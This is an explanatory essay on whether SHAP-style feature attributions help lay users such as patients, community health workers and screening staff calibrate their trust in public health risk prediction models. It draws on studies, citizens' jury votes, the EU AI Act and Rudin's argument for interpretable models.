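# Post hoc explanations such as SHAP and trust in public health prediction models

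## Prediction models in public health, their users, and what trust means

A risk prediction model uses facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to have a disease now or develop one later. Public health services use these models to choose whom to scan, call or refer, and many of the people who act on the results have no training in statistics. Developers often attach an explanation to each prediction, typically a chart of the factors that raised or lowered it, because they expect people to trust a model once they can see what its predictions are based on. SHAP is one of the best-known methods for producing these charts.

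Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, describe a fictional patient called Joyce Acorn. She is 65, smokes 20 cigarettes a day, has difficulty swallowing, has lost her appetite and has had indigestion for a month. QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's chance of having an undiagnosed cancer, puts her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer (cancer of the stomach or gullet) at 31.90%. A SHAP bar chart below this estimate shows six factors, and difficulty swallowing has the longest bar. Her age, indigestion, smoking and loss of appetite also raise the estimate, while her body mass index lowers it slightly. The text is addressed to a GP, but Rago and colleagues also showed it to members of the public, who stood in for patients.

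Joyce's risk of 32% should lead to an urgent referral whichever bar on the chart is longest, because British guidance recommends one when the risk of cancer is above 3% (Hippisley-Cox and Coupland, 2025, *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*). If she reads the chart herself, it might let her catch an error in her record, such as being listed as a smoker when she gave up years ago, and it might make her more willing to keep the appointment. But people who say that explanations build trust usually mean that the chart will help her judge whether to believe the 32%. That is much harder, because the bars describe how the model arrived at its figure, and a bad model's chart looks as neat as a good model's.

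### Who the users are and what they decide

Joyce is an end user, which here means someone who receives a prediction and acts on it without training in statistics or machine learning. Her closest real counterpart is someone doing the NHS Health Check online, which is open to people aged 40 to 74 who have received an invitation. They fill in a questionnaire, take their own measurements and a finger-prick blood sample, and get back a "heart age" and a ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke without a GP appointment. The GP contacts them only if the results need further discussion, so many users will decide on their own whether to change anything. The NHS is still testing the service ahead of a national rollout.

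Community health workers connect patients with clinics. They are usually women with a high-school education and a few weeks of medical training, and they provide immunisations, family planning advice and care for mothers and newborns (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*). India's largest programme has over a million of them (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026, *We Are Tired of Explaining*). A worker with a diagnostic app might have to decide whether a yellowish baby needs a doctor. Okolo and colleagues gave 35 workers in rural Uttar Pradesh a mock-up of such an app, with no working model behind it, and a doll coloured yellow to photograph. The workers tended to treat the result as a definite decision rather than a prediction, and sometimes doubted their own expertise and trusted the app instead.

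Programme staff mostly decide how to allocate scarce resources. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening. Its health workers can phone only a few of these women each week. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, the system that has drawn up the weekly call list since 2022. It ranks women by how much good a call is likely to do, rather than by their risk of dropping out. A woman at high risk can therefore rank low if a call would change little. A health worker who wonders why a name is missing needs to know this before any chart of factors will make sense.

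*Predicting Treatment Interruption Among People Living With HIV in Nigeria* (Ogbechie, Fischer Walker and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that estimates the risk that someone new to HIV treatment will not return for more medicine. Clinic staff received a weekly list of patients' risks, and case managers were to add monitoring and psychosocial support for anyone at 50% or more. Much of the judgement in such a scheme is in choosing the threshold. *Machine learning risk stratification to identify people living with HIV* proposes that clinicians and programme managers set it to suit local capacity, because a lower threshold identifies more people at risk but takes more staff time.

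Screening staff have the least freedom. England's lung cancer screening programme runs two risk models on people who have ever smoked, and a person qualifies for a scan if their risk is at least 1.51% over six years on one model or 2.5% over five years on the other, according to Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital's *Invitation and lung health check*. NHS England's *Targeted screening for lung cancer with low radiation dose computed tomography* (2025) allows a junior, non-clinical member of staff to make the initial assessment before a specialist nurse does the full check. The assessor's job is to enter the facts correctly and pass anyone with symptoms to a clinician, not to weigh the score. A clinician may later review a non-clinical assessor's decision to exclude someone, but the audit covers only 1% of such exclusions each quarter, or 50 if that is fewer.

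By contrast, a hospital specialist such as a gastroenterologist who reads "32%" has seen many patients with difficulty swallowing, can tell when the figure doesn't fit the patient, and can order the test that gives a definite answer. GPs have some of the same protection. Macmillan Cancer Support describes a cancer tool for GPs whose symptom checker is meant for patients the GP is already worried about, so the score adds to the GP's own judgement. The same tool also lists patients by risk, and Macmillan expects these lists to be used by practice managers or data analysts, who don't examine patients.

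Lay users have to accept, question or disregard a model's advice without the procedures that normally constrain how professionals interpret it (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*). A community health worker may still know far more about a family's circumstances than any database contains, and the workers whom Okolo and colleagues interviewed drew on their own experience of jaundice. But most of these users lack an independent estimate of the same risk to compare with the model's.

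### Models and explanations

A *model* is a rule that uses known facts to estimate something unknown, as a taxi firm's formula uses the details of a trip to calculate a fare. Each kind of fact the model uses, such as the distance or the hour, is a *feature*, or in everyday speech a factor. If the firm publishes its rates (a charge per mile plus a fixed charge after midnight), passengers can work out the fare on paper, and the model is *interpretable*. A ride-hailing app that combines hundreds of changing quantities into one price uses a *black-box model*, because a passenger could not follow how it calculates the price even with the code.

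The passenger could still ask the app for the price of the same trip at noon, then in dry weather, and note how the price changes. Those notes would be a *post hoc explanation*, an account of a prediction that a second method produces after the model is built. If the notes list an amount for each feature, such as £4 for the distance and £3 for the rain compared with an average trip, they are a *feature attribution*. SHAP is a feature attribution method that takes the difference between one person's prediction and that of a reference person or population, the *baseline*, and divides it among the features using a rule from game theory. Joyce's baseline is a healthy 40-year-old woman who does not smoke, so the bar for age reflects Joyce being 65 rather than 40.

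The Nigerian HIV model is a black box in this sense. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and no case manager could trace a client's risk through all of them. Pagsuyoin, Ng and colleagues (2025) raise the same difficulty about deep-learning models that forecast outbreaks from sewage samples, in *Coupling wastewater‐based epidemiology with data‐driven machine learning for managing public health risks*. Health officials might use such models to prepare hospitals or compare interventions. QCancer is more interpretable because it is a regression, an equation with a weight for each feature. Joyce's SHAP chart is therefore a post hoc explanation of a model that a statistician could read directly.

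### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on something that might fail. Trustworthiness is how good the model is for the task, regardless of what anyone believes about it. The most accurate model is not always the best for the task. In a randomised trial, ARMMAN compared a version of its system trained to predict the women's behaviour as accurately as possible with one trained to produce the most useful call list. Compared with a group that received no calls, the first version reduced the loss of listeners by 10% and the second by 31%. Verma and colleagues conclude that a slightly inaccurate model that leads to better decisions is more useful than an accurate one that does not.

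Reliance is what users do with a prediction. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) traces the distinction between trust and reliance to Lee and See, two automation researchers who defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Either can occur without the other. The lung screening assessor relies on the risk score because the protocol requires it, whatever she thinks of it. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. In the Nigerian field test, health workers thought well of a tool they had used little. Of the 48 who gave feedback, 36 called it useful, although over 15 weeks the model had scored only 25 clients, none above 25.7%, and so had never triggered the extra support.

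Trust is *calibrated* when it is high where the model is reliable and low where it is not. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter condition from research on automation, which is that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A patient who trusts a good risk app because it looks professional has the right amount of trust by luck, because they would trust a bad app with the same design just as much.

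Miscalibrated trust does its harm through reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. With the Nigerian model as the example, the possibilities are these:

| | Case manager follows the model | Case manager overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance: a client who would have stopped treatment gets extra support | Under-reliance: the manager dismisses a correct warning and the client stops treatment |
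| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance: the manager accepts a mistaken "low risk" and the client stops treatment | Appropriate override: the manager doubts a mistaken "low risk", phones the client and keeps them in care |

When trust rises generally, cases move from the right-hand column to the left in both rows. This prevents some under-reliance and creates some over-reliance, and the balance depends on how often the model is right. The Nigerian model classified about 85 of every 100 clients in the test data correctly. Suppose three case managers each see 100 such clients. The doubtful manager follows the model 60% of the time and the convinced manager 80% of the time, and neither can tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones. The discerning manager can sometimes tell them apart. The managers' figures are invented for illustration.

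| Case manager | Times model followed | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 60 | 34 | 9 | 57 |
| Convinced | 80 | 17 | 12 | 71 |
| Discerning | 78 | 10 | 3 | 87 |

An explanation that turned the doubtful manager into the convinced one would raise trust and lead to 14 more correct decisions. But a well-designed logo could do the same, and always following the model would do better still, with 85 correct decisions. If the model were right for only 40 clients in 100, the same rise in trust would reduce the correct decisions from 48 to 44. The discerning manager follows the model slightly less often than the convinced one but makes more correct decisions than both other managers and the model alone. These counts treat all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. For example, a needless phone call does far less harm than a client stopping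 treatment.

Making people more suspicious is not enough either. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* warns that lowering trust can lead users to avoid a system altogether instead of using it more selectively. In the first table, this is a shift to the right in both rows.

### Calibrated trust and risk calibration

Statisticians use "calibration" differently. *Risk calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool gives many patients a risk of 32%, about 32 in every 100 of them should have the disease. Risk calibration is a property of the model, and researchers can check it without asking users anything.

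Hippisley-Cox and Coupland checked QCancer's calibration and found a tendency to under-predict most cancers. This affects who is referred. At the 3% referral threshold, QCancer identified 66% of the women in their English test group who had cancer, against 77% for a new version that also uses no blood tests. The new version was well calibrated in England but over-predicted in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They think this was probably because the records there lacked linked hospital data and so missed some diagnoses. Many developers report too little about calibration. *Evaluating predictive performance, validity, and applicability of machine learning models*, a systematic review of models that predict HIV treatment interruption, lists this among the models' critical shortcomings. Without calibration results, a case manager who reads "26%" cannot know whether 26 in 100 such clients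 stop treatment.

The table of reliance is also hard to apply to risks, because a 32% risk for one woman is neither right nor wrong in the way that advice to refer her can be. If the figure is well calibrated, 68 of every 100 women in Joyce's position do not have the cancer, and one who gets the all-clear may conclude that the tool failed her. A threshold turns the risk into advice, but someone must still decide what counts as right advice. Under the guidance, a GP should still take a 3% risk seriously, although 97 of every 100 people with that true risk have no cancer.

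A model's risk estimates can be well calibrated while its users' trust is not, as would happen if community health workers treated a sound probability as a definite answer. Users can also have well-calibrated trust in a poorly calibrated model. An example is a GP who refers a worrying patient with a predicted risk of 2.8% because they know that QCancer tends to underestimate risk.

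## Deciding whether end users need to know which factors the model weighs

Advocates of explanations expect a chart of factors to make users' trust follow the quality of the model. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. End users bear the consequences of acting on a prediction.
2. They cannot tell from a bare number whether the prediction is any good.
3. If they see which factors the model weighed, they can compare the model with what they already know.
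4. They can therefore accept good predictions and reject bad ones.

Papers on public health usually give a shorter version of the argument. Pagsuyoin and colleagues write that forecasting and decision-making in public health "benefit from (and often require)" explainability "to ensure user trust and accountability". Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, call it "a prerequisite for safe, effective, and trustworthy AI adoption" in mobile health apps. *The IHI Rochester Report 2022 on Healthcare Informatics Research*, which covers lay users as well as clinicians, states that "explainability leads to trust in what the system is telling the user". These statements omit a step in the full argument, in which users would come to trust the better predictions because they compare the model with their own knowledge.

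Some of the same authors have reservations about SHAP. Pagsuyoin and colleagues warn that people without a strong statistical background may struggle to interpret it, and the Rochester report calls for research that goes beyond showing features and their contributions.

The influential paper *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a feature attribution method. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then compare these factors with their own knowledge of flu to decide whether to believe the prediction.

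### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known early evidence comes from the same paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad model for telling wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The model then predicted "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

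Researchers showed ten predictions from a model that distinguished huskies from wolves to 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the model had labeled a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing the pictures with explanations that highlighted the parts of each image that led to the prediction. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25.

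The second result is more convincing, because the students had clearly learned something true about the model. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. The test included only a bad model, so every loss of trust counted as a success, and a student who had become suspicious of all models would have scored as well as one who had understood this one. There was also no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and being asked the same questions again may have made some students look harder. Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately chose participants who knew what it means for a model to learn an accidental pattern.

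A less famous experiment in the paper is closer to the case of lay users. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two models to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied on coincidental patterns in the data, such as the word "Posting" in the message headers, which appeared in 22% of the training examples and almost always in the atheist ones. The researchers trained the other after removing many of these misleading words from the data. The first model scored higher on test posts from the same collection (94.0% correct against 88.6%) but lower on a fresh set of religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%).

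Crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning then compared the two models' explanations for up to six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each. They were good at choosing the model that would do better in the real world, even though its test score was lower. Other crowd workers improved the worse model by marking words for the researchers to remove, which took an average of 3.6 minutes a round.

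People without training can use explanations to find a serious fault in a model. But these workers only needed to know that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and they were choosing between two models rather than deciding whether to believe one prediction. In public health, the people who choose between models are usually the ones who buy or commission them.

### What users can compare with the chart

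Joyce, the fictional patient with a 32% risk of cancer, bears the consequences of the prediction about her. In the Nigerian HIV programme, the case manager acts on the score, but the client bears most of the consequences. Both have good reason to want an accurate model, but that doesn't mean either needs to see which factors it weighs.

It is more plausible that lay users can't judge a number on its own, since most have no estimate of their own to compare it with. But a list of factors is only one way to help them judge it. If Joyce learned that about 32 in every 100 people with her result had cancer, she would have better grounds for believing the figure than the bars could give her.

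A patient can catch some of a model's faults by comparing the chart with what she already knows. She can check the facts about herself, and she might also notice a factor that doesn't belong. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, and anyone who saw "patient number" near the top of a chart would be right to worry. But she can't check whether the bars are the right length. If a model gave difficulty swallowing twice its proper weight, its chart would look just as sensible to her as a sound one. To notice the error, she would need to know how common the symptom is among people with and without the cancer the model predicts, which is the kind of information she relies on a model or a doctor for.

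Knowing which factors a model weighs can also mislead users. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. A patient who saw "asthma lowers your risk" might reject an accurate prediction because it contradicts common sense. Much worse, she might believe it and conclude that she could safely stay at home.

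Doctors and nurses have more to compare the chart with, but a review of 16 studies of hospital staff, seven of which used SHAP, found that staff had difficulty reading SHAP plots (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*). Staff mostly used explanations to check the system's output, and their willingness to accept a result depended partly on whether it matched what they already thought about the case. That is a reasonable test if the clinician is usually right, but a community health worker who is new to a condition would only be testing the model against a guess.

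Even a successful comparison doesn't guarantee the right verdict on a prediction, because a model can reach a wrong answer for sensible reasons. In another of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, an image model mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME showed that it had relied on the fretboard. They wrote that this explanation enhances trust in the model despite the wrong answer, because it shows that the model isn't behaving unreasonably. That may be fair as a view of the model as a whole, but for a patient with a single wrong prediction, the explanation has made the mistake more believable. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of language models which found that explanations increased people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike.

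### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Some bioethicists reply that medicine has never made explanation a condition of trust. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Persuasive explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, patients should ask how well a model has performed in careful tests, and a health service puts them at risk if it chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain.

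Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar position based on the weaknesses of the explanations themselves. They describe how current methods can fail when applied to decisions about individual patients. Until better methods exist, they recommend rigorous internal validation (on held-back data from the same source) and external validation (on data from elsewhere) as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They advise against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

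Afroogh and colleagues go further and want to replace explanation as a way to earn users' trust. Ghassemi is one of their many co-authors, so their paper partly develops the 2021 argument rather than independently supporting it. They argue that an explanation that captures how a complex model works will be too complicated for most users, and one that users can follow will leave out or misrepresent what the model does. They would instead have experts in each field test and certify a model's predictions, much as regulators approve a drug such as acetaminophen (paracetamol) based on clinical trials, although its mechanism is not fully understood.

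The dilemma is easier to escape than it sounds. Under Afroogh and colleagues' definition, a fully faithful explanation would turn a black box into an interpretable model, so any explanation of a black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They also write mainly about deep neural networks and language models, whereas many health models, such as QCancer, are much smaller. For these smaller models, the practical question is how far the explanation departs from the model and whether the difference matters for the decision. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's exact reasoning. It can give users a working sense of how the model behaves, make a clinician and a model more accurate together, and help the clinician justify a decision. However, their defence concerns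 clinicians, and at least the last two benefits assume a professional who has to form and defend a judgement.

Testing can overstate a model's accuracy, as it did with the religious posts. The model got 94% of its test answers right but only 57% on new material, because the test data shared incidental patterns with the training data. Unlike a drug's chemistry, a model's accuracy can also change with the population or the way clinics keep their records, as happened to the new version of QCancer outside England. A model therefore has to be tested on people like those who will use it, and tested again when conditions change.

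A chart of factors would not have helped a patient in Scotland discover that her predicted risk was too high, because it would not have revealed the missing hospital data that probably caused the error. The strongest case for looking inside a model is therefore for developers, auditors and health authorities to do so before they release it. End users need to know what those people found. The main limitation of testing for end users is that it can't protect them from errors in their own data, since a model that is accurate on average will still produce a wrong result for someone whose record is wrong.

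### What users say they need

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put the choice to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, broadly representative of the English population, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the evidence. They considered three imaginary systems in each of four settings. The most accurate system beat human experts but gave no explanation. The least accurate fell short of the experts but allowed people to trace its reasoning from start to finish. The middle one matched the experts and came with a partial explanation, which identified the important variables but not how they mattered. The jurors voted as follows:

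| Setting | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, middle accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the health settings, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In the other settings, they put more weight on learning from a decision and finding bias in the data. The partial explanation, the closest of the three to a chart of factors, received only 7 of the 72 votes in the health settings.

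These votes show that jurors would not give up accuracy for an explanation, but ten of the 36 still thought it very or fairly important for an individual to receive an explanation of a stroke diagnosis, and 13 thought so for kidney matching. The researchers had also told the jurors exactly how accurate each system was, which most users of a health app are unlikely to know. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that the witnesses differed too. Those for the health settings included people who spoke for patients, such as someone waiting for a kidney, while recruiters and criminal justice experts spoke about the other two settings. Neither health setting asked patients to do much with the result, whereas someone might use a prediction to decide whether to give up smoking.

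In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants used a slider to trade accuracy against explainability for five applications. They valued explainability but put accuracy first. The instructions told them that a more accurate system is often less explainable, but this trade-off doesn't arise when a simple model is just as accurate.

The community health workers in rural India whom Okolo and colleagues interviewed struggled to understand the explanations in the jaundice app, yet strongly preferred an app that had them. They expected explanations to teach them new skills and to increase patients' trust in both the app and the workers. These are real benefits if the explanations are right. But a worker who can't follow an explanation can't use it to catch a mistake, and may pass unfounded confidence on to the patient.

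Islam and colleagues asked 137 people in Bangladesh to check a real symptom or health concern with one of three apps (Ada, Symptomate or WebMD) and complete a survey. Most were undergraduates, and only five used such apps regularly. Many complained that they couldn't see how the app had reached its conclusion. Some wanted to know which symptoms or parts of their medical history it had considered, which a feature attribution could show. Others wanted the sources of its data, the risks and benefits of its advice, or a doctor to confirm the result. The average rating for explainability was 3.65 out of 5, but Islam and colleagues also treat this rating as a measure of trust, so it can't show whether one leads to the other.

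The researchers also interviewed four app developers and six specialists in explainable AI, and consulted ten doctors in an interview and a focus group. One specialist dismissed LIME and SHAP as tools "for developers, not for users". Another thought that people trust a recommendation if it is short and a doctor endorses it, while a third observed that in Bangladesh many people with little education don't trust doctors either. The doctors wanted a physician to act as an intermediary between the app and the patient. None of the three apps had a Bangla version, so only people who could use them in English took part. The survey therefore leaves out those who would find explanations hardest to follow and who have the fewest doctors to ask.

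### Four purposes for an explanation

Whether end users need to know which factors a model weighs depends on why they want an explanation, because a chart of factors serves some purposes much better than others.

To spot an error, users need to see which facts about a person the model used. A plain list would be enough, although a chart draws attention to the entries that made the most difference, which is useful when a record holds hundreds. A chart is less good at showing which facts are missing from the model's data. If a health worker knows that a new mother has just moved away from her family, and a chart of the six largest factors omits the move, the worker can't tell whether it was missing from the data or given little weight.

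To contest a decision, a person needs to know more than their estimated risk and the factors behind it. Suppose England's lung screening programme turns a man away because one model puts his risk at 1.4% and the other at 2.3%. To challenge this, he needs to know the thresholds (1.51% and 2.5%, respectively), what the assessor entered about his smoking, and who can reconsider the decision. A chart of each factor's contribution can help him find the entry most worth disputing, provided that it matches what the model computes. Otherwise, he may dispute the wrong one.

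Many users want to know what to do next. The jurors who voted for partial explanations in the stroke setting hoped these explanations would help patients avoid a second stroke, and the hospital staff in Van Dort and colleagues' review wanted information they could act on. A feature attribution doesn't provide this, although it can appear to. Joyce's smoking bar compares her with a woman who does not smoke, but it doesn't show how far her risk would fall if she stopped. Similarly, treating her difficulty swallowing would not remove a tumour that caused it. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that even clinicians may mistake such associations for causes. To choose an action, a user needs evidence about its effects, which usually comes from trials or medical guidance rather than from the prediction model.

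The last purpose, gaining acceptance, is often the organisation's aim more than the user's. Ribeiro and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations, and a health service may hope for the same effect on referrals. This is a reasonable aim if the model is good and the advice is sound, since a woman who understands why she has been referred may be more likely to attend. But a convincing chart will be just as persuasive when the model is bad. The organisation therefore has to establish the model's quality first, and it can't treat a rise in attendance as a sign that people have become better at judging the predictions.

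### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats the organisation that uses a system differently from the person it affects. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that *deployers* can interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes, which includes a clinic but not a patient using an app at home. The maker must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Where applicable, the instructions must also include information that helps to explain the output. Article 13 does not prescribe SHAP or any other method, and much of the information it requires is the evidence of performance that Ghassemi and colleagues prioritise.

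Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services and sorting emergency patients by urgency. It does not cover systems that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices. In an EU country with a screening programme like England's, someone whom the programme excluded might be able to use Article 86. The main elements of that decision would include the threshold, so a chart of factors alone would probably be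 inadequate.

EU data protection law already gives people a related right when a decision is fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of how such a decision used their data. Giving them a complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that telling them how much different data would have changed the result might be.

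The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 13 follows these dates. It is less clear whether Article 86 does, because it is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk duties but depends on that chapter to define which systems are high-risk.

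The Act does not generally govern health services in England, India or Nigeria. In the UK, the citizens' juries informed guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, which advises organisations to consider the context and the effect on the people concerned when explaining a decision. Van der Veer and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the votes, and argue for rules that differ by field rather than a blanket right to an explanation.

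## Choosing between an interpretable model and a black box with explanations

The citizens' juries could get more explanation only by giving up accuracy. A health service that commissions a real model may not face this trade-off. It can often have a model that people can understand directly, and it should find out how much less accurate that model would be before it buys a black box and adds SHAP charts.

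An interpretable model's prediction is explained by the calculation that produced it, so the explanation can't misdescribe that calculation. A post hoc explanation, such as a SHAP chart, comes from a second calculation. An error in the second calculation changes the chart but not the prediction, and a user who sees both will probably not notice.

### A points score worked by hand

The simplest interpretable models in common use are points scores. Here is a made-up one for finding people who may have type 2 diabetes without knowing it:

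| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | Under 40: 0; 40–49: 1; 50–59: 2; 60 or over: 3 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | Under 25: 0; 25 to under 30: 1; 30 or over: 3 |
| Parent, brother or sister with diabetes | No: 0; yes: 2 |
| Takes tablets for high blood pressure | No: 0; yes: 1 |
| Active for 30 minutes on most days | Yes: 0; no: 1 |

| Total points | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
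| People with undiagnosed diabetes, per 100 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 30 |

Meena, an imaginary woman of 52, has a BMI of 31 and a father with diabetes. She takes no blood pressure tablets and walks to work every day. A community health worker would give her 2 points for her age, 3 for her BMI and 2 for her father. Her total is 7, so her risk is about 15 in 100. If the local service offers a blood test to anyone with at least 5 points, Meena should have one.

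The worker can also see how much a mistake would matter. If the scales are faulty and Meena's BMI is really 29, her total falls to 5 and she still qualifies. If her father also turns out not to have diabetes, her total falls to 3 and she doesn't. Because all the questions are on the page, the worker can see what the score leaves out, which a chart of the largest factors would not show. Diabetes during pregnancy isn't among the questions, so if Meena mentions that she had it, the worker knows that the 7 points don't include it.

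But she can't judge whether a BMI of 31 should be worth 3 points, just as Joyce can't judge whether her bars are the right length.

### From points to curves

Points are crude. In Meena's score, a BMI of 30 counts the same as a BMI of 45, and the risk from age jumps on a person's 60th birthday. A *generalised additive model* replaces the points for each feature with a curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

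log-odds of diabetes = starting value + f(age) + g(BMI) + h(family history) + …

The odds are the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it. The model adds contributions to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the risk between 0% and 100%. Suppose the starting value is −3.2, a risk of about 4%. Meena's age adds 0.3, her BMI 0.7 and her father 0.5, and the other curves add nothing. The total is −1.7, a risk of about 15%. Those three contributions account for the whole difference between her risk and the starting 4%.

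An *explainable boosting machine* is a modern additive model that learns a curve for each feature from data. The program takes one feature at a time, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of the result to the model and moves on to the next feature. After many rounds, the trees for age add up to a single curve, which an analyst can plot and inspect. The program can also add grids for a few pairs of features, such as age and smoking, whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the result as a simple sum of contributions that gives an exact explanation of each prediction.

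But a health worker could not use 37 such graphs the way she uses five questions. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what supposedly interpretable models would predict. Participants were less accurate when the calculation had more steps. A boosting machine is therefore interpretable mainly to analysts and doctors who have time to study it.

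### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that developers in medicine, criminal justice and other fields where errors do serious harm should build interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes.

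One of Rudin's objections is that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model to approximate COMPAS, found that the simpler model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other facts that are correlated with race. This objection applies less directly to SHAP, which divides up the black box's own prediction instead of building a substitute model. But SHAP can still attribute a prediction to the wrong features, depending on how a developer sets it up.

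She also worries about how people combine a score with what they know. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't realise this. Long questionnaires also lead to typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and if staff get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. For Meena's five questions, the figure would be about 5%. This is an argument for using few features, whether or not the model is interpretable, since a boosting machine with 130 inputs would have just as many typing errors.

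These objections would matter less if black boxes were much more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy generally requires complexity, at least for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns. In data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS. In her work predicting electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance more by using the models' results to find and correct problems in the data.

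Rudin uses the *Rashomon set* argument to explain why she expects to find simple models that are also accurate. With a limited amount of data, many models will perform almost equally well, although they disagree about individual people. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include one simple enough to read. Rudin offers this as a reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular disease. The argument also implies that a model's reasons shouldn't be read as facts about health. If several risk scores are equally accurate, one may give 3 points for a high BMI and another 2. The points show exactly how each score calculates risk, but not how much BMI affects health.

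### Images, free text and the cost of development

The argument for interpretable models is weakest for photographs and recordings. Nobody can write a points score for the pixels in a picture of a baby with jaundice. Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of an image with parts of its training images. For example, it classifies a bird as a sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from, but they were harder to train, and recognising birds is a very different task from diagnosing newborns.

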